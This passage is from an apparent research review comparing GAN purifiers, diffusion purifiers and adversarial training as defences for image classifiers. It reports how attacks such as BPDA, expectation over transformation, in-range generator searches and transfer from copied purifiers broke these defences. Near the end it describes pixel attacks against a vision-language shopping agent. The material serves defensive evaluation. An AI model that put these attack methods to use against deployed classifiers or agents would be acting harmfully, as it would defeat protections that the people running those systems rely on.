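Zhang and colleagues' purifier builds on a design called pix2pix. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, notes that pix2pix was more stable than CycleGAN but probably still invented some features. It suggests adding a separate penalty for errors in regions that matter, such as a marked tumour. Someone would have to mark those regions in the training images, and the penalty would protect only the features they marked.

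Defense-GAN can also add content that was not in the input. Chen and colleagues found that some of its reconstructions belonged to no class, although they examined only attacked inputs.

### The conflict between clean and attacked images

A longer search makes several of these errors rarer, but it also copies more of an attack. The table shows Samangouei and colleagues' results for different numbers of search steps, with ten starts and Model F trained on reconstructions. The attack is black-box FGSM with a budget of 0.3.

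| Steps | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% | 80.4% | 40.4% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% | 91.0% | 48.1% |
| 200 | 98.6% | 92.1% | 91.5% | 51.2% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% | 94.9% | 51.3% |
| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% | 95.9% | 55.2% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% | 96.4% | 53.4% |

On both datasets, clean accuracy was highest with the longest search, while accuracy under attack peaked earlier. When the attacker has added a perturbation $\delta$ to an image $x$, the search minimises

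$$\|G(z) - (x + \delta)\|_2^2 = \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 - 2\,\langle G(z) - x,\ \delta\rangle + \|\delta\|_2^2.$$

The first term on the right is the distance from the clean image, which the defender wants to reduce. The middle term lowers the total when the output differs from the clean image in the same direction as the attack. The last term doesn't depend on the code. Early on, the search can reduce the total most by getting the overall shape right, which helps with clean and attacked images alike. Later, it can reduce the total more by reproducing whatever part of the perturbation the generator can produce. On a clean image $\delta$ is zero, so this problem doesn't arise.

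The best number of search steps depends on what share of inputs are attacked. On MNIST, going from 400 to 1,600 steps raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 2.5 points. The longer search therefore gives fewer errors overall as long as attacks make up less than about 27% of inputs. This threshold is approximate because the scores varied between runs. It also treats every error as equally serious, although a bank, for example, may care much more about one successful attack than about several ordinary mistakes.

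Going from one start to twenty, however, improved accuracy on both clean and attacked digits, probably because the extra starts helped the search avoid the wrong digit. With only 100 steps, the search had little time to copy the noise.

The conflict also appears with a much better generator. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used StyleGAN2 to purify photographs of faces before a classifier checked whether the person wore glasses. They tested three ways of finding the latent code under an adaptive attack with a budget of 16/255.

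| How the code was found | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| Encoder, then search | 99.4% | 26.4% |
| Encoder only | 94.0% | 75.0% |

The method from Chai and colleagues, an encoder followed by a search, had the highest clean accuracy but left the classifier very vulnerable to the attack. The encoder alone was far more robust but misclassified about 6% of clean images, compared with 0.6% for the combined method. The encoders came from different papers, so the search may not explain the whole difference. Search alone had lower clean accuracy and robustness than the combined method, which shows that a poor purifier can reduce accuracy on clean images without making the classifier more robust.

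Diffusion purifiers require a similar choice about how much noise to add to the image. Nie and colleagues and *ADBM* (2024) both found that accuracy on unattacked images fell as the purifier added more noise.

### Does retraining on reconstructions solve the problem?

Some, but not all, of these errors arise because the classifier has never seen reconstructed images, and training it on them can correct those errors. For example, if a generator always blurs collars in the same way, a classifier can learn to recognise coats with blurred collars.

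Retraining the classifier on reconstructions improved its accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. With one start and 100 steps, Model F labelled 56.0% of clean reconstructions correctly when trained on originals and 84.3% when trained on reconstructions. With ten starts and 1,600 steps, those figures were 91.3% and 96.4%.

The last figure looks suspiciously high. None of the four undefended classifiers that Samangouei and colleagues tested on original Fashion-MNIST images scored above 93.5%, and a reconstruction contains no more information about the label than the original does. The reconstructions may have been easier to learn from, but the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

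Retraining helped much less when the search had failed. On MNIST with one start, retraining raised accuracy from 64.4% to 70.4%, while using twenty starts without retraining raised it to 97.5%. Retraining also did little against the attack on Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy with one start rose from 33.8% to 35.0%.

No classifier can recover information that the purifier has removed. For a reconstruction $r$, the best it can do is choose the most common label $y$ among the images that produce $r$, so its accuracy cannot exceed

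$$\mathbb{E}_r\left[\max_y P(y \mid r)\right].$$

Suppose 90 handwritten Os and 10 Qs all come out of the purifier as the same O. The best possible classifier labels them all "O", so it is right 90% of the time but gets every Q wrong. Retraining on these images can even harm the classifier, because ten of them show an O but are labelled "Q".

Chai and colleagues' results fit this limit. They averaged the classifier's predictions for a real photograph with its predictions for generated variants of it. On the three types of car, adding the variants raised accuracy from 96.6% to 96.9%, and further training on generated images raised it to 97.9%. On cat faces in 12 classes, the variants helped only after such training, and then only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the variants did not help, with or without the training. This was also an easier test than purification, because the real photograph still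 contributed to the averaged prediction. A purifier cannot safely keep the original, because the attack would reach the classifier with it.

Retraining also means the defender can no longer simply add the purifier to an existing classifier. Reconstructing the 50,000 training images of Fashion-MNIST at 0.675 seconds each takes over nine hours on one graphics card, or about three days with 1,600 steps. If the defender later changes the generator or the search settings, the reconstructions change too, and the classifier may need retraining.

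### Which images and people are affected?

The averages in these studies do not show which classes of image or groups of people are mislabelled most often. Neither Samangouei and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report results by class for Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, or by demographic group for the faces in CelebA.

The 11-point drop on Fashion-MNIST could mean that the classifier mislabels almost every image in one of the ten equal classes. The eight-point drop on CelebA could come from mislabelling every photograph of a group that makes up 8% of the test set.

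A GAN defence may cause more errors for some groups of people than for others. Bau and colleagues' generators omitted some kinds of objects, and a classifier trained on Ravuri and Vinyals's generated images failed completely on a few classes. Similarly, a GAN that has seen few faces with a certain feature may reconstruct those faces badly or replace the feature with a more common one. But none of these experiments measured whether a GAN purifier's errors differ between groups of people. To find out, a defender would have to count the errors caused by the defence separately for each group.

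## How can an attack make the GAN itself cause the error?

A purifying GAN is also a neural network, and an attacker can mislead it in much the same way as they would mislead a classifier. In the clearest documented case, the purifier moved attacked images further from the originals instead of restoring them.

### How APE-GAN failed

Shen and colleagues published the code of their single-pass purifier, APE-GAN, and invited others to break it. Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke it in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They had not planned to attack APE-GAN, but added it while studying MagNet, a purifier built from autoencoders (networks that compress an image and rebuild it), because the two designs are so similar.

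Shen and colleagues had attacked the classifier alone and then cleaned the resulting images. Carlini and Wagner applied their existing $L_2$ attack, unmodified, to the generator and the classifier together, as a single network. They tried to make this network classify each of 1,000 test images as a randomly chosen wrong class.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled after cleaning, attack on the classifier alone | 1.5% | 30.5% |
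| Mislabelled after cleaning, attack on both networks | 100% | 100% |
| Average change needed without APE-GAN ($L_2$) | 2.04 | 0.43 |
| Average change needed with APE-GAN ($L_2$) | 2.17 | 0.72 |

The size of the change is more informative than the 100% success rate, because this attack can keep enlarging the change until it works. APE-GAN forced the attacker to make changes 6% larger on MNIST and 67% larger on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is a real gain, but the changes needed without APE-GAN were very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.72 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about three of its 255 brightness steps.

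Carlini and Wagner then found that cleaning moved the attacked images further from the originals, from an average distance of 4.3 to 5.8. Both distances are larger than those in the table, and the paper doesn't name the dataset they come from, so only the comparison between them is useful. In the published pictures, cleaning also darkened the faint lines that the attack had added.

### The generator as a second target

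For a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$, the output of a single-pass generator is roughly

$$G(x + \delta) \approx G(x) + J\delta,$$

where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output pixel responds to each input pixel. A good purifier makes $J\delta$ much smaller than $\delta$. APE-GAN learned to do this for FGSM changes aimed at a classifier, because those were its training examples. Nothing in its training limited $J\delta$ for changes aimed at the generator.

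The attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels the generator's output, even if it would have labelled the submitted image correctly. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so an attacker can change it in 784 independent directions, and needs only one where the generator enlarges the change and the classifier is sensitive to the result. Standard software finds such directions easily.

Some of the 5.8 may be ordinary reconstruction error, since APE-GAN also alters clean images slightly. Carlini and Wagner did not measure this error separately, but the darker lines suggest that the generator enlarged the attack.

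The attacker had to change the images slightly more on average with APE-GAN than without it, so this failure doesn't mean that APE-GAN made the classifier easier to attack. The generator may have reduced the change needed for some individual images, and those would be defence-induced errors, but the averages don't show how many there were.

### Why a long search defeats ordinary attacks

Samangouei and colleagues presented the difficulty of tracing a gradient through Defense-GAN's search as a protection that grows with the number of steps. Each step adjusts the latent code:

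$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\, \nabla_z \|G(z_t) - x\|_2^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The input $x$ appears in every step, so it affects the final code through all of them.

They supported the claim with a comparison under white-box FGSM. Classifier A scored 98.8% when the search took 200 steps and 94.7% when it took 25. But a short search also reproduces unattacked digits less well, so the classifier may have scored higher with the longer search simply because that search reproduced the digits better.

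The gradient is hard to use even for an attacker with plenty of computing power. An early step's influence on the final code is a product of many factors, one for each later step. Over 200 steps, that influence would grow about 190-million-fold if every factor were 1.1, and shrink to less than a billionth of its size if every factor were 0.9. A tiny change to the image can also change which of the ten random starts is chosen, and the gradient doesn't capture the resulting jump.

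*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) classes this as one of three ways a defence can mask its gradients. The other two are operations without a usable derivative, such as rounding, and randomness, which makes the gradient from one run a poor guide to the gradient in the next.

Suppose darkening 20 particular pixels makes a classifier with masked gradients mistake a 7 for a 9. It will make that error whenever it receives the altered image, whether the attacker found the pixels by calculation, by experimenting on a similar system or by luck.

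Defense-GAN showed a typical symptom of masked gradients when an attack with no limit on the size of its changes usually failed. Such an attack should be able to fool any classifier, if necessary by replacing the whole image. Yet in Samangouei and colleagues' tests, the unlimited Carlini-Wagner attack left the error rate below 5% on the strongest model and raised it to only 30% on the weakest. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the attack had failed to find changes that would fool the classifier. They examined nine defences with claims of white-box robustness from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found masked gradients in seven. They completely broke all of the seven except Defense-GAN.

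### Adversarial examples inside the range

Athalye and colleagues first assumed that Defense-GAN always finds the image in the generator's range that is nearest to its input. They looked for latent codes that generate images close to a real MNIST digit but mislabelled by the classifier. A perfect projection would return such an image unchanged because it is already in the generator's range.

The attack always succeeded. The average distance from the original digit was about 2.1, which is 1.46 times the 1.45 needed to fool the undefended classifier. The calculation was easy because it went through the generator only once and did not involve a long search. Even a flawless version of Defense-GAN would therefore have given little protection.

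These images also fool the classifier when it is used without the GAN, so strictly speaking the GAN doesn't cause the errors. It lets the images through because it treats them as clean digits.

Well-trained GANs can produce such images too. A generator is continuous, so a small change to the code makes a small change to the image. Suppose a generator can produce both 4s and 9s, and someone gradually changes the code for a 4 into the code for a 9. The classifier's label must change somewhere along the way, and on either side of that point are two almost identical images in the generator's range with different labels.

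*On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) considers data whose classes form regions separated by clear gaps. It proves that if the latent codes come from fewer bell curves than there are regions, any continuous generator must also produce images in the gaps, however it was trained. Defense-GAN draws its codes from a single bell curve. The theorem may not fit handwritten digits exactly, since some 4s and 9s blend into each other.

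Jang and colleagues illustrated the problem with simple patterns of points on a plane, using a reversible generative model instead of a GAN. They moved points 0.2 away from two interlocking half-circles, one for each class, and used a Defense-GAN-style search to bring them back. The recovered points were on average 0.65 from where they should have been, more than three times the distance the search was supposed to undo. Some searches started on the wrong half-circle and stayed there, and others stopped on a bridge that the generator produced between the two.

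Giving each class its own bell curve, with a separate search for each, reduced the average error to 0.15. On a pattern of three spirals, the error fell from 1.52 to 0.44, which was still more than twice the original displacement. Knowing the classes therefore helped, but these experiments used data much simpler than any image dataset.

### The imperfect search and the approximate gradient

Athalye and colleagues' in-range images did not work on the real Defense-GAN because its search doesn't recover the exact code and so returns a slightly different image. An attack that aims for the smallest possible change ends just past the decision boundary, where a slight difference is often enough to restore the right label. The imprecision that makes Defense-GAN mislabel some ordinary digits also gave it some accidental protection against this attack.

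For their second attack, Athalye and colleagues used a method called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real purifier $g$ to see what the classifier $f$ will receive. To calculate the gradient, however, the attacker pretends that the purifier returned its input unchanged:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u = g(x)}.$$

This avoids the 200 steps. The approximation is crude, but a purifier is supposed to return something close to its input, so the direction is usually good enough to make progress over many attempts. This is hard for a purifier's designer to prevent, because making the output less like the input would spoil the approximation but also cause more errors on ordinary images.

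BPDA reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 55%. The attacked digits differed from the originals by an $L_2$ distance of at most about 4 (0.0051 in Athalye and colleagues' units, which divide the distance by the number of pixels). BPDA did more damage to PixelDefend, which purifies images with a different kind of generative model, reducing its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the reported 46% to 9%.

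At this point Defense-GAN still labelled more than half of the attacked digits correctly, and it was unclear whether the defence was partly robust or the attack was too weak.

### From 55% to 3%

Jalal and colleagues largely answered that question in 2019. Their attack again used images inside the GAN's range, and it allowed for Defense-GAN's imprecise search. It added many small random shifts to each candidate image and looked for one that the classifier would mislabel on average across the shifts. Such an image lies well beyond the decision boundary, so it usually keeps its wrong label when Defense-GAN returns a slightly different image.

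Accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test digits fell to 3%, at the same budget of 0.0051, for the version that Athalye and colleagues had tested, which used 20,000 search steps. Such a long search reproduces more of an attack, so the test could have been unfair to the defence. Jalal and colleagues therefore repeated it with the original 200 steps and ten starts. The reconstructions then varied more from run to run, and the attacker had to try several sizes of random shift for each digit, but accuracy still fell to 5%.

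The successful attacks did not need larger perturbations than those Defense-GAN had originally withstood. FGSM with a limit of 0.3 per pixel can move a digit by up to 8.4 in $L_2$ distance ($0.3 \times \sqrt{784}$), more than twice the distance Jalal and colleagues allowed.

In *MAD-VAE*, Morlock and Wang (2020) raised a serious objection to the 3%. The attack may turn one digit into another, and a classifier that then gives the new digit's label has made no mistake. An $L_2$ budget of 4 is enough to turn 16 pixels from black to white, and closing the top of a 4 to make a 9 may take fewer. An attack that searches the generator's range is especially likely to make such a change, because everything it produces looks like part of a digit. Morlock and Wang show a digit that appears to belong to another class after the attack changed it by an $L_2$ distance of 3.8.

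Neither group asked people to relabel the attacked digits, so the size of this effect is unknown. It would have to be very large for Defense-GAN to be an effective defence, since 97% of the attacks succeeded. This objection applies less to the earlier finding of adversarial examples inside the range, because a distance of 2.1 allows only about four pixels to change completely. Defense-GAN's robust accuracy at this budget seems to be at most 55% and is probably much lower, but the 3% figure may be too low.

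Morlock and Wang also ran the attack on purifiers that use variational autoencoders instead of GANs. Their baseline, Defense-VAE, scored between 96% and 98% under six standard attacks but only 33.5% under this attack on the latent code. Their own three versions, trained to keep the classes apart, beat the baseline under all six standard attacks but did slightly worse under the latent-code attack. They suspect that some of the digits in the latent-code attack had really changed class. Even so, the results suggest that the weakness is not specific to GANs, and that better scores on standard attacks do not reliably predict better scores on this one.

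### A realistic image can still get the wrong label

Purification assumes that a classifier will correctly label any image that looks like real data. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) tested nearly the same assumption, although they did not attack a purifier. They trained a GAN to generate images of a requested class, then searched its latent codes for images that a target classifier mislabelled. The GAN generated these images from scratch, so there was no perturbation for a defence to remove.

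These images had no labels, so Song and colleagues showed each one to five people and took the majority's answer. An attack counted as successful if the majority saw the intended class and the classifier was wrong. The table compares this attack with PGD against adversarially trained classifiers.

| Dataset | Success of PGD | Success of generated images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 59.9% | 84.2% |
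| CelebA (male or female) | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The two columns measure different things, because PGD could make only small changes to a real image, while the GAN could draw anything. For the same reason, the generated images did not disprove the guarantees of the two certified defences that Song and colleagues also tested on MNIST. One defence had a proof that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could cause errors on at most 5.8% of digits. Generated digits fooled it 88.8% of the time, but the proof did not cover them. Song and colleagues say that this is a different threat.

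When people saw a generated digit next to a real one, they picked out the generated one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some images no longer showed the digit the attacker had requested. When that digit was a 1, the majority saw a 1 in only 48% of cases for one certified defence and 57% for the other. Searching a generator's range for mistakes can therefore produce images whose real class has changed, as Morlock and Wang feared.

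Most of the MNIST images still showed the right digit, and other classifiers usually labelled them correctly. An ordinary network that had not been the target was right on 92.7% of them, so the images exploited weaknesses of the particular classifier under attack and were not simply ambiguous. A purifier with a similar generator would probably pass such images on with little change, because they already look like its own output.

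### What the usual replies are worth

Defenders have offered several reasons why an attacker could not do all this in practice. One is that the attacker won't know the purifier's weights. MagNet's designers, for example, assumed that the attacker knew the classifier but not the autoencoders in front of it, and the system chose one of several autoencoders at random. Carlini and Wagner trained their own autoencoders, attacked those and submitted the results to the real system. These attacks succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10.

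The secrecy helped somewhat, since the attacker had to make changes 37% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10 than without MagNet. The same approach should work on a GAN purifier if the attacker can get similar training data, which is easy for public datasets. Such data may be much harder to get for a purifier trained on a hospital's private scans, but these experiments did not test that case.

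An attacker cannot know which random codes Defense-GAN will start from, but can look for a change to the image that works on average over many draws. Athalye and colleagues used this method against a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers had said it was computationally impossible to attack a large number of these random patterns at once, and accuracy was still 32.8% under their strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

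Samangouei and colleagues found that it made little difference whether their white-box attacker knew the random codes. The attacker's gradients were probably useless either way, so the result is weak evidence that Defense-GAN doesn't depend on secrecy.

The time an attack takes offers little protection either. Athalye and colleagues needed less than a minute per digit to find images inside the range. They argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. The extra time can still deter an attacker who has to query a live system many times, but an attacker with a copy can do the work in advance.

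These arguments continue with newer purifiers. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses (2022)* groups purification by search with other defences that adjust the input or the model for each new image. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification (2023)* warns that randomness and repeated computation mask the gradients of such defences. *TARO (2026)*, which proposes a purifier that searches with the help of a diffusion model, reports that calculating the gradient incorrectly can still severely inflate robustness figures.

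The last common reply is to reject any input that lies too far from the generator's range. Samangouei and colleagues found that this worked well against FGSM, the only attack they tried it on, but that small perturbations were hard to detect without many false alarms. Rejection does stop an attacker from submitting an image that is nothing like the training data.

Jalal and colleagues describe a version of Defense-GAN with such a rule and state that their attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. Their experiment on CelebA doesn't support this figure. They found pairs of nearly identical generated faces, often with features of both sexes, that the gender classifier labelled differently. But none of these faces fooled the complete system, which uses an imperfect search. The 0% seems to apply only to an ideal projection.

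The rule has a more basic weakness against attacks from inside the generator's range. A genuine digit usually lies some distance from the range, but an adversarial image produced by the generator lies at a distance of zero. If the search works well, a detector that measures this distance will rate the attack as less suspicious than the genuine digit it imitates.

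## How do GANs compare with adversarial training and diffusion models?

For photographs, there is better evidence for adversarial training and diffusion purifiers than for GAN purifiers. Adversarial training gives the highest robust accuracy against the type of attack used in training, while diffusion purifiers are more robust to other types. GANs that clean an image in a single pass are faster than diffusion purifiers, but an adversarially trained classifier doesn't need a purifier.

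### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training looks for the classifier weights $\theta$ that do best when every training image carries the most damaging perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} J_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with PGD. With ten PGD steps per batch, each weight update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one, but the finished classifier runs at its normal speed.

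The formula for adversarial training resembles a GAN's objective, but adversarial training runs a new search for an attack on each image instead of training a second network to generate attacks. Zhao and colleagues suspected that their generator had settled on one direction of attack, which a separate search for each image cannot do.

Robust classifiers are usually compared on RobustBench, a public ranking that tests them with AutoAttack. Its leading CIFAR-10 model correctly labels 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of images attacked with a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the leading model has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model learned from 300 million synthetic images, and the CIFAR-100 model from 50 million.

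These figures can also fall under other attacks. MeanSparse, the CIFAR-10 runner-up, adds an operation to an already trained network. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack using BPDA, the approximate gradient that Athalye and colleagues used on Defense-GAN, cut its score to 73.10%.

### What adversarial training costs

Papers on adversarial training usually report the robust model's clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary model would have scored. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, the robust models lost an average of 7.6 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, where the perturbation budget was 4/255.

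The ImageNet figure is the most reliable because each of its 30 comparisons used exactly the same architecture. For about half of the 186 models, Bunzel had to use a related network instead. With only exact matches counted, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points, but that average is based on only ten models.

The averages also include old models. The robust ImageNet models published in 2019 had a mean clean accuracy of 62.6%, and those from 2024 had 77.4%. The best one in Bunzel's comparison, a version of MeanSparse, reached 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy. (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives first place on ImageNet to another model of the same architecture, so that ranking may have changed too.)

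If a robust model's accuracy drops by 8.5 points, the defence has caused errors on at least 8.5% of the images. The true share may be higher, because images the defence newly gets right offset some of its new errors in the average, and nobody has counted how many errors are missed this way.

The other main drawback of adversarial training is that it protects mainly against the type of attack used in training. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, list a classifier trained against $L_\infty$ attacks that keeps 70.7% accuracy against them on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy falls to 29.0% under $L_2$ attacks and 8.5% under $L_1$ attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes to the image. A defender who guesses wrong about the attack may have to retrain the whole classifier.

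### How a diffusion purifier works

Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, in 2022. It needs a diffusion model trained on ordinary images and works as follows:

1. The defender chooses a noise level $\sigma$.
2. The program adds random Gaussian noise of that size to every pixel value.
3. The diffusion model estimates the clean image behind the noise, and the program moves a small step towards that estimate. It repeats this until no noise is left.
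4. The classifier labels the result.

The purifier starts with a noisy copy of the actual image instead of searching for a latent code as Defense-GAN does, so the large shapes usually survive even if the model has never produced that exact scene. Neither method needs examples of attacks.

### Why the noise level decides so much

More noise hides more of the attack, but it also hides more of the picture. Suppose two images differ by $d$, and the program adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to one of them, chosen by a coin toss. The best possible test of which image it was is right with probability

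$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|d\|_2}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An attack that shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an $L_2$ length of 1.74. With $\sigma = 0.25$, an ideal test would still detect it more than 99.9% of the time. With $\sigma = 2$, the test would be right only 67% of the time, but by then a real detail of the same length would be just as hard to detect.

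Practical purifiers need much less noise. They only have to weaken the attack enough for the diffusion model to replace it with something more natural, and faint unnatural patterns are easier to replace than real features such as a cat's ears. The conflict remains, though, because the formula depends on the size of a difference, not on whether an attacker made it.

Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked images become statistically more alike as the noise grows. *NADD* notes that this doesn't guarantee the purified image will belong to the right class. It uses the example of numbers clustered around 1 and −1, with one cluster for each class. If a purifier starts at 1 and adds noise of 0.5, about 2% of the results fall below zero, where the nearest cluster is the wrong one. With noise of 1, 16% do. In those cases, the purifier returns a typical member of the wrong class, much like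 a GAN that turns a Q into an O.

The problem should be worse when the classes are more alike. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that clean accuracy with DiffPure was 92.5% on CIFAR-10 but only 45.2% on CIFAR-100. An ordinary network of the type used for the CIFAR-100 test scores about 81%, according to Bunzel.

### How the figures for DiffPure fell

DiffPure's random noise and long chain of calculations can both mask gradients, so attackers average the gradients over many runs on the same image, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Dou and colleagues used 200 PGD steps with 20 runs per step, so attacking each image took 4,000 purifications.

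Under this kind of attack, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 42.2% at 8/255, well below that of the best adversarially trained classifiers. But it does much better than they do when the perturbation is measured with a different norm. Huang and colleagues list 60.8% for DiffPure under $L_2$ attacks and 44.3% under $L_1$ attacks, compared with 29.0% and 8.5% for the adversarially trained classifier.

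*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on the attack. The tests used 500 ImageNet-type photographs that every system had labelled correctly, with a budget of 4/255. PGD aimed at the classifier alone fooled the classifier with DiffPure on 6.0% of the photographs. DiffBreak, a 2025 attack designed for diffusion purifiers, fooled it on 53.0%, although DiffBreak limits visible difference instead of the change per pixel. The paper's own attack, PGD with EOT, fooled it on 63.6%.

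Wang and colleagues calculated the perturbations for the last attack without using DiffPure. They used a simpler diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, then tried the perturbations on eight other purifiers. The attack succeeded on between 58.0% and 96.2% of the images, depending on the purifier. Keeping a diffusion purifier's details secret therefore protects it about as badly as secrecy protected MagNet. The paper lists Defense-GAN and APE-GAN among known purifiers but tests neither, so it's unclear whether the same perturbations would work on a GAN.

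Some of the remaining robustness probably comes from the randomness. *PurSAMERE* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 accuracies of only 16.8% and 5.0% for two diffusion purifiers under an attack that apparently fixed the random draws in advance. An attacker can't do that if the defender draws new noise each time, so these are not fair estimates of robust accuracy. But they suggest that the denoising itself removes less of the attack than the headline figures imply.

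Lee and Kim, who warned about these problems in their 2023 re-evaluation, also proposed a purifier that adds noise gradually over several runs. It kept 42.2% accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 4/255. *NADD* uses more noise than earlier purifiers and corrects the image during denoising to keep it close to the input. This raised accuracy to 44.2%. The paper calls this a record for both purification and adversarial training, but Bunzel's 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models average 46.7% at the same budget.

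### Purifiers that try to preserve meaning

AMRM-Pure tries to preserve an image's content in a different way, using a model that hides some patches of the image and fills them in from the rest. For example, the model might rebuild a hidden car wheel mostly from the visible one. Dou and colleagues found that small attacks make the model rely on unrelated patches, so it fills in the hidden ones badly.

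Their purifier uses this error as a guide. It looks for a small correction $\Delta$ to the submitted image that makes the hidden patches easier to reconstruct:

$$\min_{\Delta} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(x' + \Delta) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\Delta\|_\infty \leq C.$$

Like Defense-GAN, it runs a search for every image, but it can change each pixel by at most $C$. If $C$ is small, it therefore can't replace an unusual object with a common one.

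Dou and colleagues tested it on 512 images from each dataset and averaged five runs. On CIFAR-10, the best version had 93.1% clean accuracy and scored 75.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 63.4% for the best adversarially trained classifier in the same table. However, they cite findings that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers, and this version contains a diffusion model. Under their PGD attack with EOT, it scored 62.1%, slightly below the adversarially trained classifier's AutoAttack score. On CIFAR-100, it scored 29.9% under that attack, compared with 35.7% for adversarial training under AutoAttack.

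Purifiers in general may not restore the original image. Wang and colleagues added random noise to images and checked how each pixel of the purified output responded. The output stayed the same at relatively few pixels. At many others it shifted in one consistent direction regardless of the noise, which suggests that purifiers smooth over or redirect an attack instead of undoing it.

This evidence is indirect, because Wang and colleagues did not measure the distance between the purified images and the originals, and random noise differs from an attack. Still, it fits Carlini and Wagner's direct measurements, which showed that APE-GAN moved attacked images further from the originals. A purifier can lead the classifier to the right label without restoring the original image, so its output may not be safe for other uses.

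### A test on web pages

Most of these results come from small photographs with one main object. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested purifiers on an AI agent that reads a web shop page and picks the requested product from five. The agent, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, chose correctly on 93% of unattacked pages. The attacker could change each pixel value in the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, which was visible but left the product recognisable.

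The main purifier, DC-4, uses diffusion and denoises in four steps. Its standard version adds more noise to the regions the model attends to most than it does elsewhere. The table compares this version with one that increases the noise elsewhere, with a purifier that uses one noise level throughout, and with JPEG compression. Lin and colleagues measured the loss of clean accuracy on 200 pages and accuracy under attack on 60.

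| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Accuracy, attacker unaware of the defence | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| One noise level (0.2) | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4 | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4 with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Extra noise greatly improved robustness here and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. But when Lin and colleagues applied DC-4's highest noise level, 0.4, to the whole page, clean accuracy fell by 11.5 points and accuracy against the unaware attacker also fell, to 80.8%. Past some point, more noise destroys information the agent needs without removing much more of the attack.

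The adaptive figures are rough because they come from 60 pages. The 95% interval for standard DC-4 runs from 45% to 70%. The adaptive figures are also upper limits, since the attack averaged over only two random draws per step. The result against the unaware attacker held up better on 273 new pages with different products, at 83.2%.

Image size mattered as much as the purifier. On 250 questions about text in photographs, shrinking each image to the diffusion model's usual 256 by 256 pixels before purifying it lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points. Purifying the full-size image in overlapping tiles lowered it by 4.0 points, but only when the agent took a vote among its answers from 20 purified copies. Each copy takes 1.41 seconds, so 20 copies take 28 seconds per image if they run one after another.

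Lin and colleagues did not include a GAN. A GAN purifier that works at a small fixed image size would probably lose the text in the same way. One that searches for a latent code would also have to reproduce product photos, prices and lettering with a single generator.

### The methods side by side

This table covers CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. A cell is empty where no comparable result exists.

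| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, adaptive attack | Added time per image | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN with search (Defense-GAN) | 44% | | 3.75 s | A generator; retraining the classifier helps |
| Single-pass GAN | 89.7% | | 0.0035 s | A purifier, on attacked images |
| Diffusion purifier (DiffPure) | 92.5% | 42.2% | | A diffusion model, unless a suitable one exists |
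| Adversarial training | 93.3% | 70.7% | None | The classifier itself |

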